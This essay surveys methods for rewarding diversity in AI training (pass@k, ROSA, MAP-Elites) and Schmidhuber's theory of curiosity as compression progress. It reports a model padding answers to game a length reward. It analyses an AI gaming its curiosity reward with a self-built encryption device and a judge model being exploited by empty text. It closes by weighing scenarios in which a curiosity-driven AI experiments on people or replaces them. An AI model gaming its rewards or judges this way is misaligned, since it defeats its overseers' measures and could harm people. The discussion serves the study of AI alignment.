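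| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and programming, the new objective lowered scores by two to four points with a single attempt and raised them by five to eleven points with sixteen. On the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, it raised both scores by a wide margin. Gemma solved only 12% of its training puzzles at least once under ordinary training, compared with 84% with k = 8. With sixteen attempts, an entropy bonus did worse than k = 8 on every task, even though Walder and Karkhanis reported only the bonus's best setting.

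They also avoided the loss on single attempts by training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to k = 1. The resulting model did as well on single attempts as one trained with k = 1 throughout, and better when given several attempts.

They found that the best score at k attempts usually came from training with that k, or the closest k they had tried. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found exceptions. Its method combines the objectives for many values of k, giving less weight to larger ones, and when scored on a single attempt, it consistently beat training directly for single-attempt success.

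### Hard problems get more of the training

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, explain what pass@k changes when the designer also penalises drift from the reference model. They prove that the best policy is the same as for ordinary training on single answers, except that the reward for a correct answer is multiplied by

k(1 − p\*)ᵏ⁻¹

where p\* is the best policy's own success rate on that problem. The multiplier is large for hard problems and tiny for easy ones. The table applies their formula to two problems, with k = 8 and the drift penalty β at 0.5.

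| | Before training | Ordinary training | Training for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, one attempt | 50% | 88% | 52% |
| Harder problem, one attempt | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Easier problem, at least one success in eight | 99.6% | almost 100% | 99.7% |
| Harder problem, at least one success in eight | 8% | 44% | 84% |

On the easier problem, the pass@8 policy hardly improves, because eight attempts almost always include a success already. It therefore keeps more of the starting model's variety, but much of that variety consists of wrong answers.

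Pass@k also doesn't favour a second correct method over the first. All correct answers to a problem get the same boost, so their proportions relative to each other stay as they were in the starting model, just as under ordinary training. The coin flip in the two-method example helped only because the model couldn't tell the problems apart. Matrenok and colleagues likewise link this kind of hedging to limits on what a model can express.

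Their result also suggests that a program can estimate the starting model's success rate on each problem once, calculate the multiplier, and then train with any ordinary method that uses a single answer per problem. Matrenok and colleagues report that this performs as well as direct training on several attempts and uses a fraction of the compute.

### Why single attempts can get worse

Training to raise either pass@1 or pass@k can lower the other, even though the two rise and fall together on any one problem. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute this to the weights that all problems share, since an update that helps with one problem can hurt another.

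Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 10% but lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 80%. The average success rate for one attempt falls from 47.5% to 45%. The average chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds rises from 67% to 78%, because the model still almost never fails the easy problem eight times in a row. Training for pass@8 would therefore favour this update.

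Barakat and colleagues observed the same pattern in a small mathematics model trained for pass@8. Over five runs, its pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% while its pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. Early in training, the update that would most improve pass@8 began to point away from the one that would most improve pass@1, as expected from their explanation. The drop in pass@1 harms the many users who see only one answer, and several attempts are of little use without a reliable way to pick the correct one.

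Raising k further brings diminishing returns. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that when a program samples eight answers per problem, the measured success rate can take only nine values, from 0/8 to 8/8. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with an automatic checker.) A problem with a true success rate of 1/8 already has a pass@64 of 99.98%. At k = 64, almost all the remaining room for improvement is in problems the model solves less than 1/8 of the time, and for many of those the eight answers include no success to learn from.

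Scores at large k are also harder to interpret. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck, and recommends between 2 and 32 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. That weakens the comparison in which Hu and colleagues gave their models 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still uses 256 attempts, but also reports scores for fewer attempts because scores at large and small k can move in opposite directions.

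### Not knowing which reward is right

In the two-method example, the model should vary because it doesn't know what will work. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, build a general method on this idea. They assume that the designer doesn't know exactly which reward is right, perhaps because users want different things or because the reward model makes mistakes. So the designer supplies several possible reward functions, with a probability for each, and trains the model to

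maximise E over R [ E over y₁ … yₙ [ max R(yᵢ) ] ]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, and y₁ to yₙ are n independent answers to the same prompt. A set of answers scores well if, whichever reward function turns out to be right, at least one answer does well on it. The method is called ROSA, for "Randomized Objectives, Set Actions".

Both parts are necessary. If the model gave only one answer at a time, the designer could average the reward functions into a single fixed reward, and always giving one top-scoring answer would be optimal. If the model gave several answers but there were only one known reward function, repeating the best answer would also be optimal. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that when both parts are present, and the reward functions are equally likely and each accept a different answer, the only optimal policy gives all the accepted answers equally often.

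They also derive the best proportions when some reward functions are more likely than others. Suppose 60% of users want to hear about Lisbon, 30% about Kyoto and 10% about Quito, and the model has no information about who is asking. Their formula gives these results.

| Answers per set (n) | Lisbon | Kyoto | Quito | Chance that a single answer suits the user | Chance that at least one answer in the set does |
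|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 8 | 41% | 35% | 24% | 38% | 97% |

With sets of two, the model never mentions Quito, the least common preference, but with sets of eight, Quito's share of the answers is more than twice its share of users. The designer therefore controls the variety partly through the set size, n, which looks like a technical setting.

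GX-Chen and colleagues say their method produces diversity "without sacrificing expected reward". That holds when the reward functions are equally likely, but not in this example. If each user sees only one answer, the policy trained on sets of eight pleases 38% of users, while always recommending Lisbon would please 60%. The objective suits a user who can look through several answers and choose one.

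The experimental results agree with the theory. In one experiment, a small network generated numbers under two exactly opposite reward functions. With ordinary training, the network learned nothing because the rewards cancelled out, but with ROSA it learned to satisfy each about half the time. In another, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on mathematics, using four reward functions that each accepted correct answers in a different length range. After ordinary training, the model's answers were mostly 400 to 1,600 characters long. After training with ROSA, it gave answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate overall.

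They hoped that longer answers would explain more. But the reward functions rewarded length, and the model produced it by padding. The published example of a long answer spends 4,245 characters on a two-step sum, repeating the same calculation several times and adding general remarks about the uses of complex numbers.

The last experiment used eight judges, only six, three or one of which had the correct answer to each problem. ROSA performed better with the bad judges than ordinary training and two cautious methods that penalised disagreement among judges. This is promising for training with imperfect reward models, although ROSA wouldn't help if all the judges made the same mistake.

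The proofs cover only right-or-wrong rewards that each accept a single distinct answer, and the method handles single responses, not long series of actions. Because the model draws its answers independently, it can't do better than 75% in the two-method example. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss a method by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues in which the model writes the whole set in one response, so later answers can depend on earlier ones. This makes guaranteed success possible, but the model has to follow a strict format, and researchers disagree about whether this approach helps current models.

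### A grid of named differences

The four length ranges divide answers by a single feature, and each range has its own reward for a correct answer. Quality-diversity search, an older family of methods, applies the same idea to a grid with several features. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it with a fitness function, which scores each solution's quality, and a descriptor function, which gives the solution's position in a space of features.

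The standard method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) illustrates it with a grid that sorts designs by weight and cost. The search runs as follows:

1. Generate some random designs and put each in the cell for its weight and cost.
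2. Pick a design from the grid at random and make a slightly altered copy.
3. Measure the copy's quality, weight and cost.
4. If its cell is empty, keep it there. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever design is better.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the designs are bicycle frames and quality means strength. A light, cheap frame with a strength of 4 survives if its cell is empty or holds something weaker, even if a heavy, expensive frame has a strength of 9. Frames compete only within a cell, so variety and quality never trade against each other as they do in a weighted sum. *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2020) also points out that an altered copy can land in a different cell from its parent. A mediocre heavy frame might therefore lead to an excellent light one.

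To use the method, the designer has to specify which differences count, and that depends on the purpose. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) gives two examples from robotics: where a robot ends up and how much it uses each joint. The first would suit a robot that has to reach many places, and the second would suit one that may have to walk with a broken leg.

Named features can still be poor ones. *DEI* (2026) evolves small programs that fight one another in a shared computer memory. One of its features is a program's length multiplied by how long it survives, and the other is the share of memory it touches. A program of 10 instructions that lasts 1,000 steps and one of 100 instructions that lasts 100 steps have the same value for the first feature. If they also touch the same share of memory, the search puts them in the same cell and keeps only one, although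 they probably fight very differently.

An irrelevant feature has the opposite effect. If the grid also sorted bicycle frames into ten colours, it could fill up with ten copies of each frame. Much of the search would then go into recolouring frames, but the copies wouldn't push out frames of a different weight or cost.

Every extra feature multiplies the number of cells, so adding features to be safe soon takes a lot of computation. *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that MAP-Elites can also be slow when each solution has many parameters, because it changes them at random. Some feature spaces are hard to divide into cells, according to *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020). An empty cell may mean that no frame is that light and cheap, or that the search failed to find one.

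A designer who can't name good features could have a network learn them, but the learned features then determine which differences count, and they can miss important ones just as embeddings do. If the network keeps learning during the search, the meaning of the cells also changes, and the program has to re-sort its stored solutions.

### When paying for the end isn't enough

These methods support rewarding the end directly when variety is only a means to it. A model trained for pass@k gains nothing by adding random text to a correct answer, so this training avoids the loophole that Chen and colleagues ran into. The training results also suggest that rewarding the end can help a model find solutions more effectively than an entropy bonus does.

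But a model may achieve the purpose too rarely to learn from it. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a correct line of reasoning only if the model sometimes produces it. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, only about one in 60,000 groups of 16 attempts contains a success, and pass@k gives all the other groups zero, just as the ordinary reward does. The ARC-AGI-1 results don't contradict this, since those models already solved some of the puzzles.

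Partial credit for getting closer doesn't always help. In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, rewarding closeness to the exit led robots into dead ends, and rewarding the closest of k robots would have the same flaw. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) says that quality-diversity search was originally meant for such misleading goals, which is why its features are separate from the measure of success. When success is very rare or the path to it is misleading, the designer still has good reason to reward exploration, ideally with a bonus that disappears once the learner starts to succeed.

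The purpose that variety serves may also be impossible to measure reliably. Scoring a set by its best member then makes the problem worse, because the highest score may belong to an answer that the scorer overrates. If a reward model wildly overrates one answer in fifty, a set of 32 has a 48% chance of containing at least one such answer. MAP-Elites has a similar weakness, since an overrated design can keep better ones out of its cell. For stories, where the only available scorer is usually a reward model, rewarding the purpose may be no safer than rewarding variety.

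Sometimes the designer doesn't yet know what purpose variety will serve. GX-Chen and colleagues mention keeping a model flexible so that later training can adapt it to individual users. A writing style that nobody wants today may be useful then, but rewards for today's tasks won't preserve it.

The rule also fails when people want variety itself. Suppose a million parents ask for a bedtime story and all receive the same excellent one. Each parent may be delighted, so a reward that scores one request at a time would not discourage the repetition. The loss appears only later, when the children have all grown up knowing just that one story. ROSA would spread the answers if the designer could specify that different parents wanted different stories, but here they might all prefer the same one.

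Even this variety may serve a further purpose, such as a richer culture, but nobody can measure the richness of a culture during training. A designer who cares about it therefore has to reward differences between the answers different people receive, which means deciding which differences matter.

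## Interestingness as a goal for a powerful system

A designer who doesn't want to decide which differences matter could reward a system for whatever is interesting, as defined by a theory of interestingness. The best-known such theory comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on it since 1990. It explains why static and a blank wall are both boring, but it causes problems as the only goal of a system powerful enough to build things.

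### Interest as compression progress

Compressing data means storing it in fewer bits without losing any of it. A row of a thousand ones takes 1,000 bits if a computer stores every digit, but far fewer if it stores the instruction "write 1 a thousand times". Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, treats understanding as compression. For example, someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can record the fall of many apples by writing down the law, which is short, and a few details about each apple.

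In this theory, the learner stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to store it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the history so far, p_old and p_new are the learner's compression programs before and after it learns something, and C is the number of bits each program needs to encode that history. Both programs have to compress the same history, because otherwise every new observation would lower the learner's reward by making the history longer.

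Suppose the learner watches three lamps, each of which could come on or stay off 1,000 times. The table gives plausible numbers.

| Lamp | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never comes on, as the learner already knows | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows a coin toss | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Follows a hidden rule, which the learner discovers | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Follows the same rule, once the learner knows it | 50 | 50 | 0 |

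Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who needs few bits to store it, and interesting while that number is falling. A dark room is boring because the observer has nothing left to compress, and a screen of white noise is boring because the observer can't compress it at all. Rewarding interestingness in this sense is close to rewarding learning progress, except that the number of bits also includes the length of the observer's own model.

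Schmidhuber applies the idea to much of what people do for its own sake. Listeners tire of a song after hearing it ten times in a row, but they dislike music whose rhythm and harmonies seem arbitrary. They prefer an unfamiliar song with patterns they can pick up quickly. People who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more, presumably because they can find its patterns. A joke connects familiar ideas so that describing them together takes less space than describing them separately. Schmidhuber also recalls learning to juggle in front of a mirror and noticing an idiotic grin on his face whenever he made progress.

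The theory fits these examples, but it would also fit many others. If a listener is bored, a defender of the theory can say either that she has already learned the pattern or that it was too hard for her, and nobody can tell which without measuring what she knows. Schmidhuber suggests a better test, in which people predict patterned sequences and rate how rewarding they find the task. The theory predicts that ratings will be highest when people's predictions are improving fastest.

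### Does past interest predict future interest?

The learner gets this reward only after it has learned something, but a system that chooses its own tasks needs to know beforehand which ones are worth the effort. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress and ask whether past progress predicts it.

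Imagine a graph of the shortest possible description of some data against the computing time allowed for producing the data from it. The line is flat for a while and drops wherever more time makes a shorter description possible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another drop depends mainly on how long the line has been flat:

P(further progress) ≈ 2^−(length of the flat stretch)

They measure the flat stretch in bits of program length, a scale on which each extra bit stands for enormously more computing time. Each extra bit halves the chance of progress. The size and number of earlier discoveries hardly matter, even though existing methods often choose tasks by the size of the latest improvement. (The full formula has another factor, which can be large for long data, so the rule says little about short flat stretches.)

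The expected amount of progress depends on how the world produces its data. If the data were random, another discovery would save only about two bits on average. If they were the output of a random program, it would save about half of the bits that could still be saved. With 100 bits left, a discovery is about 99 times as likely under random programs as under random data, and the expected saving is about 2,475 times as large. But if programs that finish quickly are more likely to have produced the data, the theory predicts almost no further progress.

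These proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, about 2.5 billion programs in all, for up to 100,000 steps each. Recent progress again predicted further progress. But the programs were tiny, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect subjects such as biology and the weather to behave differently, because each discovery uncovers new puzzles. In such subjects, a long record of progress may predict further progress better than the date of the last discovery does.

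The results also concern data a system comes across, not data it arranges for itself. If a system built something that supplied an endless series of discoveries, following the advice to stay with whatever had most recently been rewarding would keep the system using it.

### The encryption device

In his paper, Schmidhuber recommends curiosity as a built-in aid for learners that rarely receive other rewards, and he says he is leaving aside whether it could do harm. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on AI alignment, he went much further at the 2009 Singularity Summit and proposed making it the main goal of an AI. He argued that gains in compression were the best and most moral goal because pursuing them would lead the AI to do science and make art.

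Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected from the audience. He retells the exchange in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (Both accounts take his side.) He suggested that the system could do better than science by building a device that works roughly like this:

1. The device generates a secret random key, say 256 bits long.
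2. It encrypts a million ones with the key and shows the system the result, which looks like a million coin tosses to anyone without the key.
3. The system adds the stream to its history. It can't find a pattern, so storing the stream takes a million bits.
4. The device reveals the key.
5. The system decrypts the stream and replaces it with a note saying "a million ones, encrypted with this key", which takes a few hundred bits. It earns a reward of almost a million.
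6. The device generates a new key and starts again.

If each round takes a second, the system earns about a million bits per second for as long as the device runs. Discovering the law of gravity might save far more than a million bits, but the system can discover it only once. The system also learns nothing about the world from the device, because the ones were boring before the device hid them and are boring again afterwards.

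Banning encryption wouldn't solve the problem, because the device could show a million digits of π from a secret starting place and then reveal the place. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of π look random even though a short program can calculate them all. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, penalising one bad option often just leads the system to choose a similar one.

### Charging for time, and other replies

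Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, discusses a similar example by Steve Rayhawk, in which a program turns a short random seed into a very long sequence that appears random, and the learner then sees the seed. Looks shows that the learner's reward depends on how it measures a description's complexity.

If only description length counts, and the learner can use any program however slow, the learner gets almost no reward for seeing the seed. A short program could try every possible seed until one reproduced the start of the sequence, so the sequence already had a short description. Yudkowsky's stream also has a short description before the device reveals the key.

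Schmidhuber also gives a version of the cost that includes running time:

cost = length of the program in bits + log₂(running time)

Saving one bit then counts as much as halving the time. Looks calculates that this leaves only a small reward in Rayhawk's example. In Yudkowsky's example, the time to try all 2²⁵⁶ keys counts as about 256 bits, while the time to decrypt a million bits with the right key counts as about 20. Learning the key therefore saves about 236 bits rather than a million. But the system could choose longer keys. A 10,000-bit key would save almost 10,000 bits, so counting time reduces the reward from the device but doesn't eliminate it.

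Looks also sees a more basic problem with this defence. The principle is meant for learners with limited computing power, and such a learner could never finish the search. It would have to store the whole stream until it saw the key, and would then earn the full reward.

Looks's own fix is to weight the data so that compressing a pseudorandom sequence earns nothing, while compressing books or images of faces earns something. This probably counters the device, but the designer now has to list what is worth understanding, which the theory was supposed to determine.

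Schmidhuber's formula counts the bits saved, whatever kind of regularity saves them. A defender could also point out that he often writes about discovering new kinds of regularity, and that the device offers nothing new in kind after the first few rounds. But to reward only new kinds, the designer would need a record of old kinds and a rule for telling kinds apart, both of which a novelty reward also needs.

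One of Schmidhuber's earlier designs, from 1997, might resist the trick better. Two programs bet against each other on the results of experiments, and the loser pays the winner. A program that already had the secret key could win such a bet, but its opponent can refuse to bet and presumably would after a few losses. Betting doesn't increase the programs' combined total, so neither has an endless supply of reward. This is only a guess, since Schmidhuber doesn't discuss the encryption device.

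The counterexample refutes the claim that a powerful system would do science and make art if it maximised only compression progress. Yudkowsky calls the encryption device the maximum of Schmidhuber's goal, but his argument only requires that the device earn more reward than science and art do. Something stranger might earn even more. The objection doesn't rule out using compression progress as a training bonus. A simulated robot in a maze can't build an encryption device, and a bonus that disappears once the robot has learned its task gives it little reason to try.

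The counterexample suggests that Schmidhuber's theory leaves something out, though it doesn't prove that he is wrong about people. People enjoy crosswords and detective stories, which also hide an answer and then reveal it, but they would soon tire of a puzzle whose answer was always a million ones. Looks concludes that people value compression progress mainly on things they already care about, such as faces and relationships.

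His other caveat is that people's preferences between rewards can change as the rewards get closer. People tend to value a reward r that is t days away at about r/(1 + t). Today, 6 units due tomorrow are worth 3 and 10 units due the day after are worth 3.3, so a person prefers to wait for the 10. Tomorrow, the 6 units will be worth 6 and the 10 units only 5, so the same person will take the 6. Looks suggests that this is why people like experiences that stop them from consuming the interest too quickly, such as concerts, which set the pace for their audience.

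### Asking a judge

People could supply the weights that Looks proposes by saying whether each new task or text was interesting. But people are slow, and their judgment has limits. Hou's trainers had to stop when they could no longer tell which of her movements were new.

Some researchers therefore use a language model to judge what is interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe OMNI, a framework for open-ended learning, in which a system keeps generating new tasks and learning from them. OMNI uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find worthwhile and new, on the theory that the model has learned human taste from human writing. A later version, OMNI-EPIC, applies the idea to simulated environments written as code.

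Using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting can prevent a lot of wasted training. If a system has learned to collect six stones, a language model can immediately identify collecting seven as hardly a new task, whereas learning progress can't be measured until the system has practised it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the approach works in practice, but they doubt how far it will generalise. A machine may learn nothing from a task that would teach a person something. A language model also has no special information about what it is itself about to learn, and human writing offers little guidance in fields that people haven't explored.

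These are good objections if the aim is for the machine to learn as much as possible, but human taste is what the designer wants if the aim is a world that people find interesting. A judge with human taste would probably also reject Yudkowsky's device, because people find a million ones dull even if a machine encrypts them repeatedly.

The judge may approve tasks that only seem interesting. Suppose a program generates 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are interesting, and the judge approves 90% of the interesting tasks and 2% of the dull ones. It approves 90 interesting tasks and 198 dull ones, so more than two-thirds of the approved tasks are dull. Training on those approvals would reinforce the judge's mistakes.

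With text, the easiest way to get approval may be to sound original without saying anything. In Parikh's pilot, wordiness and odd formatting were enough to distort the embedding measure. A language model that judges meaning should be harder to exploit, but training against it gives a system thousands of chances to find empty phrases that score well. AI-written research ideas already pass as new when a judge doesn't know of a similar earlier paper.

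Requiring both the judge's approval and measured compression progress would rule out empty text, which teaches the system nothing, and the million ones, which the judge finds dull. But the device could encrypt *War and Peace* instead. The judge would approve of the novel, and a system that already had a copy could replace the decrypted text with a short reference to its copy, earning the full reward without learning anything new.

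### Would a curious AI preserve people?

Elon Musk has made the best-known public case for curiosity as a goal. In April 2023, he said that an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because people are an interesting part of it (The Decoder, 2023). He compared this to the way people respect chimpanzees and would not exterminate them. When he launched his company xAI that July, he said that it would try to make its AI "maximally curious" rather than explicitly program morality into it (TechCentral). His reason was that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than people.

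His latest statements have a different emphasis. In an interview that Tablet magazine released in December 2026, published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he argued that people should remain as a backstop because nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, and he praised the idea of giving AI the goal of maximising humanity's freedom of action. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "imbue AI with those values", referring to values such as freedom of thought and expression. This sounds much closer to programming morality than his 2023 proposal did.

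The original argument is still worth answering, whether or not Musk keeps repeating it. It depends on four premises, which are that the system values interestingness in the right sense, that it finds people interesting, that it couldn't use the same resources to make something more interesting, and that it would treat people well if it kept them because they're interesting.

Even if designers reward curiosity throughout training, the system may not come to value interest in the right sense, since a reward need not become a goal. If it did learn to maximise compression progress, it might prefer the encryption device to people. The best reply is that Musk asks for an AI that seeks the truth about the universe as well as being curious. Such a system would have no use for the device, since it could learn nothing about the universe from it. Adding truth-seeking is an improvement, but nobody has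 a formula for it as clear as Schmidhuber's, and a designer would still have to specify which truths are worth finding.

The claim that people are interesting seems easier to defend. According to CMSWire, Musk said at the launch that consciousness appears to be extremely rare, since nobody has found evidence of it anywhere else. But in Schmidhuber's theory, even something rare or complicated is interesting only while the observer is still learning about it, so a system that came to understand people completely would find them as dull as the lamp whose rule it already knew. A defender can answer that people keep changing. They invent things, argue, and start new fashions, so a system that understood everyone alive today would still have something to learn from their children. People would then stay interesting for as long as the system couldn't predict what they would do next.

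The comparison with planets and asteroids doesn't support the third premise, because a system that could take people apart, or take over the land and energy they use, would compare people with whatever it could make instead. It might make many kinds of artificial minds, or simulated histories that run a thousand times as fast as real ones. Musk himself expects millions of times more digital intelligence than biological intelligence. If new ideas came in proportion to intelligence, people would supply fewer than one in a million.

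The best defence is that keeping people would take few resources and they would be impossible to replace. They live on one small planet, and a system with the rest of the solar system would gain little by taking it. Life on Earth is also the result of billions of years of history that the system couldn't rerun. But a system that maximises interestingness has a reason to take even a small gain. It could also keep detailed records or a small sample of people instead of all of them. If it valued people by the count bonus, which is 1/√N for the Nth example of something, the first person would be worth 1 and the eight-billionth about 0.00001. This premise is probably the weakest of the four, because it requires people to be more interesting than anything a far more capable designer could think of.

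Even if the system kept everyone alive, it might not treat them well. Dazed (2023) objected that people are extremely curious about nature, yet they have destroyed rainforests, wiped out species and driven orcas to the brink of insanity. Most of that damage came from other motives, such as the demand for timber and land, so it mainly shows that curiosity offers weak protection when it competes with other motives. A system without those competing motives might do better.

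But curiosity alone can do harm. Researchers who want to know how an animal responds to hunger or isolation have to make some animals hungry or isolated. A curious system could learn a great deal from wars and famines, and it would have no reason to prevent them unless it cared about something besides learning. In the Tablet interview, Musk compared a superintelligence watching nations fight and make peace to people who watch groups of chimpanzees attack each other and simply take notes. In 2023 he had used the example of chimpanzees to argue that people would be safe.

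A system whose goal was to learn as much as possible about people would probably leave some of them alone and experiment on others. A defender of this goal can reply that free and healthy people do more interesting things than captives, and that interference spoils the observations. Biologists often prefer to study animals in the wild for this reason, but they also run experiments, because some questions can't be answered any other way.

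In 2023, Musk offered curiosity only as the best approach he could think of. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 24% chance of holding. That would be a poor guarantee, but a curious AI could still be better than one whose goal had nothing to do with people. It would be worse than one designed to care about people directly, if anyone knew how to build that. Musk's proposal to give AI the goal of protecting human freedom is an attempt to design such an AI, and that goal would protect people whether or not they were interesting.

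### Novelty as one value among several

Interestingness fails as a system's only goal, but it may still be worth including as one of several. A system whose only goals were health and contentment would have no reason to avoid a future in which everyone is healthy and content but keeps reliving the same excellent day, forgetting it each night. Nobody in that future would discover anything, write a new song or grow up to be different from their parents. Many people would see this as a terrible loss.

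*Unforeseen maximum* connects such cases to the claims that human values are fragile, so an outcome missing one important part may be worth very little, and that they are complex, so no simple formula captures them, just as no 1,000-byte program is likely to reproduce the text of *Hamlet*. Neither claim is certain. Some people might be glad to live the same perfect day forever and would deny that such a life had lost most of its value. But the example requires only that novelty matters to many people, not that everyone agrees how much.

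Schmidhuber's own theory also treats interest as only one of the things people enjoy. It deliberately excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day or a song that reminds someone of a first kiss. People also value some repetition, such as rereading favourite books or going back to the same beach every summer, and a system that maximised novelty would have no reason to let them do these things.

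If a designer added novelty to a list of other goals, something like the encryption device could still earn enough novelty reward to outweigh the rest. A cap like DIVER's would prevent this, because novelty could then add only a limited amount to an outcome that was already good. The designer would still have to say what makes an outcome good.
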